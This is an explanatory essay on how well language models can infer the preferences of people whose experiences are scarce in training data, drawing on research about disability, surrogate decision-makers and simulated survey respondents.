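# Aligning AI models to people whose experiences are scarce in training data

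## What does it mean for someone's experience to be scarce in training data?

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in line with what people intend and value. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn what people want mostly from text, the bulk of it from the web, and from recorded human judgments about which answers are better. Some experiences are rare in both sources. A *scarce experience* is a life situation about which training data contain little text, or little written by the people who live it. Many disabled people, speakers of rare languages and prisoners have such experiences. How well a model can still infer what they want is an open question. They share many wishes with everyone else, and a model may be able to infer some of the rest from similar cases.

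A *preference* is what a person would choose or endorse for themselves, as shown by their own answers or choices, not what a doctor, parent or charity thinks would be good for them. This definition simplifies a little, because people do not always have a settled view for a model to find. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, makes this point about household energy, which most people have thought little about: a model that proposes an answer may be forming the preference as well as reporting it.

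### A blind traveller asks for advice

Suppose a blind woman asks a chatbot to plan four days in Istanbul. Her request leaves out much of what would make the plan good. She may want to know how the hotel room is laid out, or how the staff treated earlier blind guests. Both concerns came up in *Experience-Sharing to Support Inclusive Travel for Blind and Partially Sighted People*, for which Bandukda, Azmi and colleagues (2024) talked to twelve people recruited through an East London organisation. Other needs are hard for sighted people to guess. In Wanderlust's *What's it like to travel as a blind person?*, a blind traveller describes asking hotel cleaners on arrival not to touch anything, because shoes moved by ten centimetres can take half an hour to find.

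General knowledge about blindness would give the model only part of what it needs to know about a blind traveller. Of the people Bandukda and colleagues spoke to, three said they enjoyed travelling alone, three travelled with family and five often went in groups with other blind people (one person gave more than one answer). Temperament varies too. Amar Latif, the subject of National Geographic's *Meet the adventurer Amar Latif making travel more accessible to the blind*, went up to a champion at a Turkish oil-wrestling festival and asked to touch him to find out how big he was. In *Travel Well with Tech*, a study of everyday journeys by the British sight-loss charity RNIB, sighted people chose words like "ease" and "freedom" to describe a good journey, while people with sight loss chose "safety" and "comfort". A model could fairly conclude from those answers that blind travellers want caution,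 and it would then misjudge someone like Latif.

A model planning the blind woman's trip to Istanbul can easily go wrong in two ways. It can plan for the usual sighted tourist, with viewpoints and a map, or for a stereotype of a blind one, with short outings and a companion for each. The second plan repeats the old misconception that leisure travel is for the sighted. Either plan might suit some blind travellers, but to suit this woman other than by luck, the model needs to know how blindness changes a trip, have evidence about her in particular, and recognize which missing details to ask her about.

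### How preferences get into a model

In the first stage, pretraining, a developer has the model predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text, and adjusts the model's internal numbers whenever the prediction is off. Nobody labels anything as a preference, but to predict the next line of a hotel review well, the model has to learn patterns in what guests complain about. The same holds for diaries, forum threads and advice columns. The model also learns what people say about each other. *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations (2026)* traces models' attitudes to disability, including a tendency to portray disabled people as lacking independence, to this material.

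Next, the developer uses human comparisons to train the model. Raters see two answers to the same request and pick the better one, and their choices form a *preference dataset*. The developer uses this dataset to train a *reward model*, a second model that tends to give higher scores to the answers raters preferred. The developer then adjusts the language model to produce answers that score higher. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

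Raters' own lives influence which answers they prefer. If two Istanbul itineraries differ mainly in that one opens with a famous view, a sighted rater may pick that one, and the reward model will then score similar itineraries higher. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms (2026)* says that the procedure aligns a model to the preferences of a group of annotators. According to *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem (2026)*, its usual design also aims at average preferences and smooths over legitimate differences, so a small group's judgments count for little unless the developer deliberately gives them more weight. Some developers add a written charter of principles to the training, and a few have drawn such principles from public deliberation. This is one form of *participatory elicitation*, which means finding out what people want by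 involving them directly in setting or judging a model's behaviour.

The last source is the conversation. What a user types does not alter the trained model, but it changes the information the model can use. For *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) interviewed twelve disabled adults in the United States, who mostly told assistants what they needed for the task at hand and named a diagnosis only when asking medical questions. Memory features now carry such remarks into later chats. This means a screen-reader user doesn't have to repeat her needs in each chat, but a diagnosis mentioned in a question about medication can also come up in a conversation about dinner.

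Conversation can make up for much of what training data lack. The woman going to Istanbul can tell the model about the cleaners and the shoes, and then it no longer matters that few web pages mention them. But she can correct only the mistakes she notices, and a correction helps only if the model can infer what follows from it. *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance* (Chang, Natalie and colleagues, 2025) includes exchanges in which blind people told ChatGPT's live video mode that they could not see, and it kept pointing out things to look for. That system dates from late 2024, which is old for this field, but the problem is more general. When a user says "I am blind", the model has to rely on its training for most of what that implies about walking down a hallway.

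### Three routes to scarcity

A group can be missing from the data because little text exists in its language. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) lists the number of speakers of thirty languages beside each language's share of pages in a 2026 crawl by Common Crawl, an organisation whose archive of the open web many developers use for training. English has 41% of the pages. Tagalog, with about 80 million speakers, has 0.010%, and Icelandic, with 370,000, has 0.038%, so Icelandic has roughly 800 times as many pages per speaker as Tagalog. Tamil (85 million speakers) and Basque (750,000) have equal shares, although the count probably misses some Tamil pages because language detection works less well outside the Latin alphabet. Common Crawl acknowledges that its data have always leaned towards English.

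The size of a group is therefore a poor guide to how much it appears in training data. *Structural Silence* (Roy and Roy, 2026) makes the same point about Bengali, which has about 285 million speakers but under 0.5% of web content. The paper adds that the software that cuts text into tokens works best on Latin script and breaks Bengali into smaller fragments. In its illustration, a five-token English phrase becomes thirteen tokens in Bengali. A model therefore learns less from each Bengali page.

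The little text that exists may also come from only a few sources. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries (2026)* calculates that state media accounts for 17.8% of the Uyghur text in FineWeb-2, a large multilingual collection of web text, 8.3% of the Turkmen and 6.8% of the Khmer. These shares may partly reflect how the collection's makers crawled and filtered the web. A model is unlikely to learn what Uyghur speakers want from state media. Many of the smallest languages have no standard spelling, as *Oral to Web (2026)* notes of minority languages in Bangladesh, and even a perfect crawl of the web would find very little text in them.

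However, an experience can be common in training data even when the language of the people who have it is scarce. Burkert and colleagues attribute Tagalog's tiny share to the dominance of English on the Philippine internet. Filipinos do write online, and training data may include a great deal of English text about what they want. It is less clear how much that helps someone who writes only Tagalog.

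With disability, the problem is usually who wrote the text, not how much of it there is. The World Health Organization's *Disability* (2023) estimates that 1.3 billion people, 16% of humanity, have a significant disability, and much has been written about the subject. *In-group text* is text about a group by its own members, and *out-group text* is text about it by others. Medical articles, charity appeals, parents' blogs and news features all add to the text about disability without recording what a disabled person would choose. Out-group text probably makes up most of it, but this is a judgment of plausibility, not a count, and the balance surely differs between, say, deafness and profound intellectual disability.

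Crawlers also can't reach some of the best in-group text. The travellers in the East London study swapped tips in WhatsApp and Facebook groups, and one complained that there was no natural public platform for them. Those who do publish are also a skewed sample. Someone who writes for a travel magazine is probably bolder than the people RNIB calls "hesitaters", who lack confidence with travel, technology or both. A model that relied only on published accounts by blind travellers might suggest activities such as horse-riding to a nervous person.

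Confinement and rules keep some people, such as prisoners, from publishing. Many prisons bar or tightly limit internet access, and staff may read outgoing letters. Court records, crime reporting and television drama provide plenty of text about prisoners, but text by prisoners comes largely from letters, prison magazines and memoirs written after release. These sources favour people who write easily and have had time to reconsider. Better web crawling would not change this, since the missing text never reached the web.

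Prison is the clearest case but not the only one. WHO notes that during the COVID-19 pandemic, disabled people living in institutions were cut off from the rest of society, and some were reportedly sedated or locked up. In rural Bangladesh, only 36.5% of individuals use the internet, compared with 71.4% in the cities, according to the official survey that Roy and Roy cite. These circumstances can easily overlap in one person. A deaf prisoner whose first language is a little-documented sign language has almost no way to get their experience into the data.

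### Serving a person, predicting a person, speaking for a group

The question "Does the model understand blind people?" covers several jobs with different standards of success. In the Istanbul case, the user is present and the model's job is to help her. It succeeds if she ends up well served, which is possible even after a poor first guess, provided the model asks her questions and uses her answers.

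That isn't possible when a model has to predict an absent person's wishes, as when an automated assistant has to rebook her hotel while she is in the air. Fell distinguishes acting for a person from standing in as the person, where the test is whether the model's answer matches what she would have said or done. A personal agent that makes choices on her behalf has to do both. Researchers often set up standing-in tasks by *persona prompting*, which means telling a model to answer as a described person, such as a 40-year-old blind woman in Ohio. The description can be a line of demographics or a full interview transcript. *Missing the Margins* (Sen, Lutz and colleagues, 2025), a review of 211 papers, similarly distinguishes impersonation, where the model answers as a member of a group, from personalization, where it responds to one.

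A model's third job is to speak for a whole group. A city council might ask a model what the city's blind residents think of a new street layout, and treat the replies like survey responses. A *simulated respondent* is a set of answers used in place of a real person's, and *fidelity* is how closely such answers match real ones, whether in the average, in the spread or person by person. The council needs the spread to match because, if the residents disagree, a single typical opinion would misinform it, however well the model expressed that opinion.

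This last job belongs to *pluralistic alignment*, the work of making models serve people whose values and preferences differ. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models (2026)* contrasts it with aligning everyone's model to a "Silicon Valley default". Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, split it into separate aims, using the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. A model can lay out the range of positions people actually hold (Overton pluralism). It can answer faithfully from a stated standpoint, such as putting access for people with limited mobility first (steerable pluralism). Or it can reproduce how common each answer is (distributional pluralism), which they write as

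$$P_M(y \mid x, g) \approx P_H(y \mid x, g)$$

Here $P_H$ is the share of people in group $g$ who give answer $y$ to question $x$, and $P_M$ is the probability that the model gives it.

A model can be better than another at predicting individuals but worse at representing their group. In Wu and Bodhwani's invented figures, 50% of a group want to expand car-free streets broadly, 30% want exemptions and 20% want no change. A model that answers "expand broadly" for everybody is right about half the individuals, but it leaves out the group's other views. This is *flattening*, making the members of a group sound more alike than they are. A model that instead draws each answer at random in the proportions 50, 30 and 20 represents the group perfectly, but it is right about a given person only 38% of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²). Testing only individual accuracy would therefore select the worse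 model for representing the group, and testing only group accuracy would select the worse model for predicting individuals.

A model can likewise be accurate about a whole population but wrong about the groups inside it. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, where 80% of one and 20% of the other favour an option. A model that reverses the two groups still gives the correct overall figure of 50%. When a group is small, the errors don't need to cancel out like this. If it makes up 1% of the population, a model can be wrong about every member and shift the overall result by at most one percentage point.

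User satisfaction is limited evidence that a model can predict what people want. A model that asks good questions can satisfy all its blind customers while its unaided guesses about them remain poor, and this may go unnoticed until someone uses the model to predict the views of people who aren't there to answer. A model can also predict a woman's wishes correctly and still serve her badly if it acts on the prediction without letting her change her mind. Even a perfect forecast of what blind residents think would not amount to consulting them, because they would have had no chance to raise something a council never thought to ask about.

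The reason people's experiences are scarce in training data affects how easily they can correct a model. A blind person with a phone can usually object to a bad answer. Someone who speaks only Tigrinya can object too, but in a language the model may handle poorly. A prisoner with no access to a chatbot can't object at all. When a prison official asks a model which courses the inmates would like, the model has to guess from its training data and the official's description of the inmates, and nobody in the conversation has the experience to tell if the guess is wrong.

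## How well do people predict the wishes of those whose lives they have not lived?

A prison official who asks a model what inmates want could ask a colleague instead, but the colleague would also be guessing. Doctors often make similar guesses about their patients, and grown children about their parents. Researchers, mostly in medicine, have compared many such guesses with what the people themselves say they want. The results give a baseline for judging a model, since one that is wrong a third of the time may be predicting a person's wishes about as well as their spouse would.

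### The disability paradox

Many people with serious disabilities rate their lives as good, while people without those disabilities expect such lives to be poor, a mismatch researchers call the disability paradox. In *The disability paradox*, Albrecht and Devlieger (1999) interviewed 153 disabled people. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3% said their quality of life was good or excellent. Both contented and discontented people said their quality of life depended on a balance of body, mind and spirit and on their relationships. This interview sample can't show what share of all disabled people would say the same, and nearly half of this group did not call their lives good. But the figure suggests that a good life with a serious disability is not a rare exception.

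Doctors probably see more disability than most people do, and most of them still expect it to make life worse. In *Physicians' Perceptions Of People With Disability And Their Health Care*, Iezzoni, Rao and colleagues (2021) asked 714 American doctors how the overall quality of life of people with significant disability compares with that of people without one. In total, 82.4% answered "a little worse" or "a lot worse". The response rate was 61%. The question was about disability in general, so the answers can't show whether doctors think differently about deafness and severe mental illness. Personal experience doesn't seem to remove the expectation. Of the doctors, 36.2% said that they or a family member had a significant disability, and even if everyone who didn't answer "worse" was in this group, at least about half the group must have answered "worse".

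These two findings conflict less than they seem to, because a doctor can believe that disabled people's lives are a little worse on average and also that most of them are good. *Facts About Disability and 'Quality of Life'* (Gill, 1999), compiled for the campaign group Not Dead Yet, cites a 1994 survey that offers a closer comparison. Of people with high-level quadriplegia, 86% rated their quality of life as average or better, while only 17% of emergency staff thought theirs would be if they became quadriplegic. A campaign group has reason to pick striking studies, and the staff were imagining their own futures, not predicting their patients' answers. Still, these factors seem unlikely to explain a gap of 69 percentage points.

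Elliott and Tsuchiya (2022), in *Do they just know more, or do they also have different preferences?*, note that people living in a health state usually value it more highly than people who only imagine it, but that the size and direction of the difference vary with the condition and the method. Marsh (2019), in *What's Wrong with "You Say You're Happy, but ... " Reasoning?*, cites evidence that disabilities acquired late often lower well-being permanently, even after people have adapted. Someone who knows of the disability paradox and assumes that everyone adapts fully would therefore make new mistakes.

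Expectations about quality of life can affect who gets treated. *Disability, Quality of Life, and Vitalism in End-of-Life Care* (Stahl, 2025) recounts the case of Michael Hickson, a quadriplegic man with a brain injury who caught COVID-19 in 2020. His doctors decided against a ventilator, and he died. His wife recorded a doctor telling her that aggressive treatment would be futile because Hickson didn't have much quality of life, and confirming that this referred to his paralysis and brain injury. She believed he had a good life and would have wanted treatment. It is unclear whether a ventilator would have saved him, and the hospital could not comment publicly on the case. Hickson could not speak for himself, so both his wife and the doctor were predicting, but only his wife had known him before he entered the hospital.

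### Why outsiders guess wrong

Graham (2021), in *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, summarizes the main explanations for why people misjudge lives they have not lived. One is the focusing illusion, in which people who imagine an unfamiliar life concentrate on what would be different. A sighted person who imagines going blind thinks of the lost views and probably not of the friends, music and political arguments that would remain.

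People also underestimate adaptation. Someone with a new disability finds other ways to do things and may change their goals. For *What underlies the difference between self-reported health and disability after stroke?*, Mavaddat, Sadler and colleagues (2021) interviewed stroke survivors in England. One was a woman in her late eighties with a significant disability who called her health good. She aimed to do one more thing each day than the day before, a measure an outsider would be unlikely to think of.

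A third explanation is that people use the rating scale differently. Graham notes that people asked about their health tend to compare themselves with others around their own age, and that they answer differently when researchers approach them as patients rather than as members of the public. A "7 out of 10" may therefore mean different things to a disabled person and a non-disabled person. But Graham also reports research suggesting that this can't be the main cause of the gap.

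Each explanation calls for a different remedy. Facts about daily life with a condition might correct a focusing illusion. They would help less if living with the condition changes what people care about, because a well-informed outsider would still want different things from the people who live with it.

Elliott and Tsuchiya looked for a change of this kind in data from 802 British adults, who had chosen between pairs of imagined lives that differed in health and length. They reasoned that someone with severe depression may know more than others about depression but has no special knowledge of pain. If such people also value freedom from pain differently, their priorities must differ, not just their knowledge. They found that people with serious anxiety or depression judged pain to be worse than similar people without those problems did. This suggests that better information alone won't close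 the gap, but the evidence is tentative because the comparison didn't rule out that the anxious or depressed respondents were also in more pain and so knew more about it.

### Is there really a paradox?

Koch (2000), in *The illusion of paradox*, disputed the idea a year after Albrecht and Devlieger published it. One reason for doubt is that "quality of life" has no settled meaning. Pols and Limburg (2015), in *A Matter of Taste?*, point out that some questionnaires ask people to rate their happiness while others ask whether they have trouble walking. A cheerful wheelchair user would score high on the first kind and low on the second without contradiction.

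Pols and Limburg studied Dutch patients with ALS, a disease that progressively paralyses the body, as they decided whether to have a feeding tube. Early on, many saw the tube as a symbol of decline. Later, when eating a meal could take much of the day, it could be a relief. Some refused it because they felt it would disfigure their bodies, while others didn't care how it looked. An average score for "quality of life with a tube" would hide these differences, and a prediction of a patient's wishes made at diagnosis could be wrong a year later.

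Another objection is that the paradox treats impairment as if it led directly to a bad life. *Explaining the disability paradox* (Fellinghauer, Reinhardt and colleagues, 2012) analysed a health survey of 18,760 people in Switzerland and found no direct statistical link between impairment and how healthy people felt. The two were connected only through circumstances such as social support and paid work, and through what people could do. In the paper's example, Tim uses a wheelchair and has a supportive wife and good equipment, so he isn't limited in his activities. Bob is isolated and can't find work, so he may be limited. The paper concludes that the paradox "seems to dissolve" once circumstances are taken into account. The survey can't show what causes what, because it captured a single point in time, and it asked about health rather than life as a whole. But it suggests that a predictor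 who knows only someone's diagnosis is missing much of what matters.

We also can't tell what someone would choose in a particular case from the fact that they rate their life as good. Stahl warns against assuming that disabled people who value their lives want doctors to prolong them in any condition. In a study that Marsh cites, 58% of people with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralysed, did not want resuscitation if their hearts stopped. Researchers have to ask about such choices directly to find out how well other people predict them.

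### How often relatives get it right

When a patient can't decide, doctors usually turn to a surrogate, most often a close relative, and ask what the patient would have chosen. To test surrogates, researchers ask patients which treatments they would want in an imaginary case, and separately ask the surrogates to predict the answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* gives the example of a major stroke that leaves the patient in a coma and dependent on a breathing machine.

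Shalowitz and colleagues (2006), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, pooled 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates predicted the patients' wishes correctly 68% of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them for the role, or when the two had already discussed the patient's wishes. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (2024) reviewed studies that used scenarios involving cognitive impairment and found a median agreement of 71%, ranging from 33% to 100%.

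Raw percentages like these can make predictors look more accurate than they are. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* (2013) reports 76.5% agreement among 200 pairs, which is higher than the pooled figure, but most patients gave the same answer to most of the questions. The table compares the surrogates with a rule that ignores the individual and always predicts the patients' most common answer.

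| Choice put to the patient | Surrogates right | Commonest answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
| Clot-removal procedure or the drug | 87% | 90.5% |
| Standard clinical trial or the drug | 74% | 78.5% |
| Adaptive trial (its design changes as results come in) or the drug | 49% | 58% |

The rule of always predicting the most common answer is more accurate than patients' relatives in every comparison. But using it requires knowing the most common answer, which in practice would take a survey of other patients. The rule is also wrong about every patient with an unusual wish, and these patients most need someone who knows them.

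A statistic called kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance. For the choice between the drug and no treatment, 97.5% of patients wanted the drug and 97.5% of surrogates predicted it. Two people answering independently at those rates would agree 95.1% of the time, so

$$\kappa = \frac{0.960 - 0.951}{1 - 0.951} \approx 0.18$$

where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no more than chance. For the adaptive trial, kappa was −0.02. A model's score on questions like these needs the same correction before anyone compares it with a relative's.

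Couples also overestimate how well they know each other's wishes. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) asked 667 Swiss adults aged 50 and over how important their partner would find various things at the end of life, such as staying mentally aware or not dying alone. On average, they matched the partner's exact answer on a four-point scale for 5.1 of 11 items. When answers were scored only as important or not important, they matched on 8.6. On three medical treatments, they averaged 1.9 correct answers. More than 80% said they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well. The more confident respondents tended to be more accurate, but confidence was too high overall.

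Surrogates err partly because they mix in their own wishes. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* (2020) found that surrogates believed they should follow their partner's wishes but couldn't entirely put their own aside. Some errors may also come from different attitudes to risk. A surrogate who knows what the partner values may still accept a risk the partner would have refused.

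It is less clear whether discussing patients' wishes with them beforehand helps surrogates predict those wishes. Shalowitz and colleagues found no benefit, but two small studies in the dementia review did. In one, surrogates who had listened to the patient discuss their values with a researcher predicted better than surrogates who hadn't. A structured conversation can bring up details that surrogates need and that a general conversation about the end of life may leave out.

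These studies all treat the patient's answer as correct, but the patient is usually imagining a condition they have never been in, and may be subject to the same focusing illusion as everyone else. The ALS patients who dreaded the feeding tube and later welcomed it would have misled a surrogate who remembered their earlier views perfectly. The 68% accuracy figure for surrogates measures how well they predict what patients say now. Nobody knows how well their predictions would match what patients would want when the time came.

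### Adults with Down syndrome and the people who answer for them

Some people have others answer for them for much of their lives. *Quality of life in adults with Down syndrome* (Ijezie, Healy and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 39 studies, 11 of which used answers only from proxies such as parents and paid carers. Where the review could compare proxies' answers with those of adults with Down syndrome, the adults rated their own quality of life higher.

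The gap depended on the subject. In one of the studies, proxies rated the adults' personal development lower than the adults did and were more doubtful that the adults could make decisions on their own. The two groups' ratings did not differ significantly on rights. In another study, about who mattered in the adults' lives, the adults tended to name friends and colleagues, while family members were more likely to name paid staff and organisations. Families sometimes assumed that friends the adults felt very close to gave no important support, or did not know about these friends at all and so could not have reported a wish to see them.

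A proxy may still be the better judge of some things, such as whether a person can manage money safely. Speech difficulties can also get in the way of self-reports, and people may agree with whatever an interviewer suggests. But these problems come partly from how people are asked, and Ijezie and colleagues point to simpler questionnaires, interviews and picture-based questions that let more people answer for themselves. All the studies came from high-income countries, so the evidence covers only some of the people concerned.

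### When is a person's own answer the right one?

When someone's own answer differs from an outsider's guess, the outsider may still be right, because people can adjust their wishes to bad conditions. Philosophers call a wish formed in this way an adaptive preference. A man who has lived in an institution for thirty years may sincerely say he doesn't care to choose his own meals, but he might have said something else if anyone had ever offered him a choice. The classic examples are slaves and oppressed women who say they are content. Some people apply the same reasoning to disability. They argue that disabled people say they are happy because their minds have adjusted to a limited life, so their testimony shows little about whether the life is good.

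The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes replies that this argument could be used to dismiss almost anyone. As Marsh explains, one could just as well tell a gay man that he only thinks he is happy being gay because he has adapted to it, and hardly anyone today would accept that. Barnes adds that refusing to believe disabled people because of prejudice wrongs them, a kind of wrong that the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls testimonial injustice. Barnes's reply fits the wider view she defends in *Disability, Minority, and Difference* (2009), that disability can be a harm in a restricted sense but is not a sub-optimal feature.

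A defender of the adaptive-preference argument can say that the cases differ, because slavery is bad whatever slaves say about it. That is true of slavery, but saying the same of disability assumes what is in dispute. The defender needs some reason, independent of outsiders' intuitions, to think that a particular wish comes from deprivation. There is such a reason in the case of the man in the institution, since anybody can check that he has never had a choice of meals, but being deaf or blind isn't enough by itself.

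Marsh finds Barnes's reply valuable but overstated, and argues that how far to trust testimony depends on what it claims. A deaf woman who says that she values being deaf is very well placed to know. If she has always been deaf and says that she would have been no happier as a hearing person, she is comparing her life with one she has never had. A claim that disabled people in general are no worse off needs evidence from many disabled people, who disagree about this. Marsh quotes a woman with brittle bones who insists that "the disorder itself is not good", whatever wisdom has come from living with it. Barnes's account covers only physical disability, as Carter notes in *Minority Minds*, so it doesn't automatically extend to depression or Down syndrome.

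The adaptive-preference argument implies that someone testing predictions should treat self-report as one piece of evidence and correct it where conditions have been poor. If outsiders make the corrections, they may bring back the low expectations that 82.4% of doctors expressed. In Barnes's view, a disabled person's testimony should get the same credit as anyone else's, and someone who wants to overrule it needs a reason they would also accept for overruling a non-disabled person's.

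Much of this dispute is about well-being rather than preference. On some theories of well-being, certain things are good for people whether or not they want them, so someone can sincerely misjudge how well their own life is going. A preference is what someone would choose or endorse, and it is much harder for an outsider to know that better than they do. Self-report is therefore the best available standard for judging predictions of someone's wishes, even when people disagree about what is good for that person.

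How reliable the standard is depends on the question, though. Asking about a specific choice works better than asking people to rate their lives as a whole, and they need to know their options and be free to turn them down. A prisoner who picks woodwork from a list of two courses shows which of the two he prefers, but very little about what he would choose from a college prospectus. When someone's options have always been narrow, a researcher can offer more and ask again, which respects the person's judgment without treating the first answer as final.

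## How closely do simulated people match real people's answers?

Surveys are slow and expensive, while a language model can fill in a questionnaire in seconds. In *Out of One, Many* (2022), Argyle, Busby and colleagues gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, short backstories based on real respondents to an American election survey and had it answer political questions as those people. They called these simulated respondents "silicon samples" and reported that their answers reproduced opinion across demographic subgroups. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), however, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues compared models' opinions with those of 60 American demographic groups and found mismatches that persisted even when they steered the models towards a particular group. The models reflected the opinions of people over 65 and widowed people especially poorly.

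Later studies have been just as mixed, partly because they measure different things.

### Three levels of fidelity

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) define three kinds of fidelity in *Item-Mean Surrogates*. Simulated answers have item-mean fidelity if they match the *item mean*, which is the average human answer to one question. They have distributional fidelity if they also match the spread of human answers, and individual fidelity if they match each person's answers.

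Suppose four people rate a jazz concert at 20, 40, 60 and 80 out of 100. A model that predicts 50 for all of them gets the average right. One that predicts 80, 60, 40 and 20, in that order, also gets the spread right but is wrong about everyone. Either model might be good enough for estimating ticket sales, but an assistant buying a ticket for one of the four needs to predict that person's rating accurately.

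Few researchers check whether simulated answers match those of individual people. Ahn and colleagues found 52 empirical papers that used simulated respondents. Of these, 35 tested only the average answer to each question, 11 tested the distribution of answers, and six compared predictions with each participant's answers across several questions. Reports that a model "matches human responses" are therefore usually about averages.

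### Which life would you prefer?

*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that models can predict what people want. The researchers showed pairs of life stories to a broadly representative sample of about 2,900 Americans and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. An example in the paper, printed only to show the format, follows Mia, a folk musician who tours with her brothers, collects cowboy boots, never marries and dies of meningitis. The researchers randomly varied details such as income, hardship at work and age at death to measure how much each one mattered. Participants made almost 30,000 choices, and GPT-5.4, then OpenAI's frontier model, chose between the same pairs. Nobody had published the survey's results yet, so they can't have been in the model's training data.

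Two people who saw the same pair agreed 61% of the time and disagreed 39%. When both options are about equally popular overall, the correlation is the difference between these figures, 0.22. The correlation between GPT-5.4 and a person was 0.33 when the model answered at once and 0.36 when it reasoned first, which means they agreed about 66% and 68% of the time. To guess which life a random American would choose, it is therefore better to ask GPT-5.4 than another random American.

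But another random American is a weak baseline, because people have their own tastes and answer inconsistently. When they saw the same pair of stories again four weeks later, they picked the same one only 74% of the time. GPT-5.4 was much more consistent, and it could do well just by choosing the story most people like.

Abdel Haq and colleagues therefore estimated how often the model knew what most people like. They assumed that people sometimes choose at random, and inferred from the repeated pairs that this happens 30% of the time. With this noise removed, an average of 80% of people preferred one life in a pair and 20% preferred the other. They also assumed that the model either identifies the majority's preference, with probability $\lambda$, or picks a side at random. For the version that answered at once, this gives

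$$0.326 = \lambda \times 0.699 \times 0.912 \times 0.592$$

Here 0.326 is the correlation between the model and a person, 0.699 is the share of choices that people don't make at random, and 0.912 is the same share for the model. The last number is the majority's average share minus the minority's. Solving for $\lambda$ gives 86%, or 92% for the version that reasoned first. (The model would side with the majority slightly more often than these figures, because a random pick matches the majority half the time.) These estimates are very uncertain, with standard errors of about 12 percentage points, so the true figure could be as low as about two-thirds or as high as 100%.

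The model also came close to people's valuations of whole lives. The researchers expressed the appeal of each of 28 basic stories as an equivalent amount of income. When the model answered without reasoning first, its valuations accounted for 84% of the variation in people's. It did less well on particular trade-offs, such as how many years of life people would give up for a higher income. Relative to income, it gave a longer life 44% more weight than people did and hardship at work 32% less, although the researchers could not rule out that the true differences were zero. Reasoning first made the model better at predicting which of two lives people would choose but worse at these trade-offs, and it then overvalued longevity by 126%.

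Giving the model more information about respondents barely helped it match their choices. The researchers told GPT-5.4 each person's age, gender, marital status and number of children, and the correlation between its choices and people's rose from 0.326 to 0.330. They then added the person's answers to eight questions about attitudes, such as whether they would rather die than live with debilitating pain. This raised the correlation to 0.356 for the version that answered at once but lowered it from 0.356 to 0.331 for the version that reasoned first. The added details changed many of the model's choices, but the new choices weren't much better than the old ones.

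By the study's estimates, always predicting the majority's preference would match a random person's choice about 71% of the time. Predicting each person's true preference would match about 85% of the time, with the remaining mismatches due to people's own inconsistency. Good use of personal information could therefore add up to 14 percentage points, but it improved GPT-5.4's predictions by at most about 1.5 points.

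### What the average leaves out

Ahn and colleagues studied the part of people's answers that averages miss. Suppose a woman says that she would enjoy a jazz concert 84 out of 100, and the item mean is 50. Her deviation from the item mean is +34. A month later she answers the same question with 76, a deviation of +26. The part that persists, about +30, is *stable signal*. The rest, +4 the first time and −4 the second, is *noise*, which might come from her mood or from careless clicking. (Two answers from one person give only a rough idea of the split, so the researchers estimated it across thousands of people.)

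The stable signal also has two parts. If the woman rates most things 5 points higher than other people do, then 5 of her 30 points reflect that general habit, which Ahn and colleagues call the person signal. The other 25 reflect her particular liking for jazz, the person-by-item signal. Her first answer is then

$$84 = \underbrace{50}_{\text{item mean}} + \underbrace{5}_{\text{person}} + \underbrace{25}_{\text{person-by-item}} + \underbrace{4}_{\text{noise}}$$

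A model can predict the mean answer to an item without any information about the person answering. To test whether models also predict how individuals differ from the mean, Ahn and colleagues took four public datasets with existing simulations, subtracted the item means from both the human answers and the predictions, and calculated how much of the variance in people's deviations the predictions explained.

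| Dataset | Model | Variance in deviations explained | Spread of the model's answers, as a share of people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twin-2K-500 (2,058 Americans, over 500 questions each) | GPT-4.1-mini | 5.3% | 58% |
| Megastudy (18 later studies with people from the same pool) | GPT-4.1 | 4.4% | 63% |
| American election survey | GPT-3 | 10.8% | 99% |
| SocSci210 (social science experiments) | A fine-tuned Qwen model | 1.8% | 49% |

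Argyle and colleagues released the GPT-3 predictions with their early, favourable study. The predictions' spread almost exactly matches that of real answers on the four attitude questions analysed here, but they explain only about a tenth of the variance in how individuals differed from the average. This fits the study's original claim, which was about subgroups rather than individuals.

Twin-2K-500 participants answered some of the questions twice, typically about four weeks apart, so their stable deviations can be separated from noise, which no model could predict. Ahn and colleagues found that 61.2% of the variance in deviations was stable. Nearly all of this, 54.8 percentage points, was person-by-item signal, meaning people's lasting opinions about particular things. The model recovered about a tenth of that signal, while people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58%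 of it.

The model did better on policy questions than on others. It recovered 13.4 percentage points of person-by-item signal on ten questions about whether participants supported various policies, but only 0.4 on the 29 questions outside that task, where people's opinions were nearly as stable. This is probably because a person's politics and demographics predict their views on policy well but most other things very poorly. The personas may also have contained useful clues that the model missed. Using the same personal records, a simple regression trained on other participants' answers to each question explained 15.4% of the variance in Twin-2K-500, about three times as much as the model. The regression had an advantage, since the model was given no answers to the target questions. But the regression also left most of the stable signal unexplained, which suggests that much of the information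 was not in the records.

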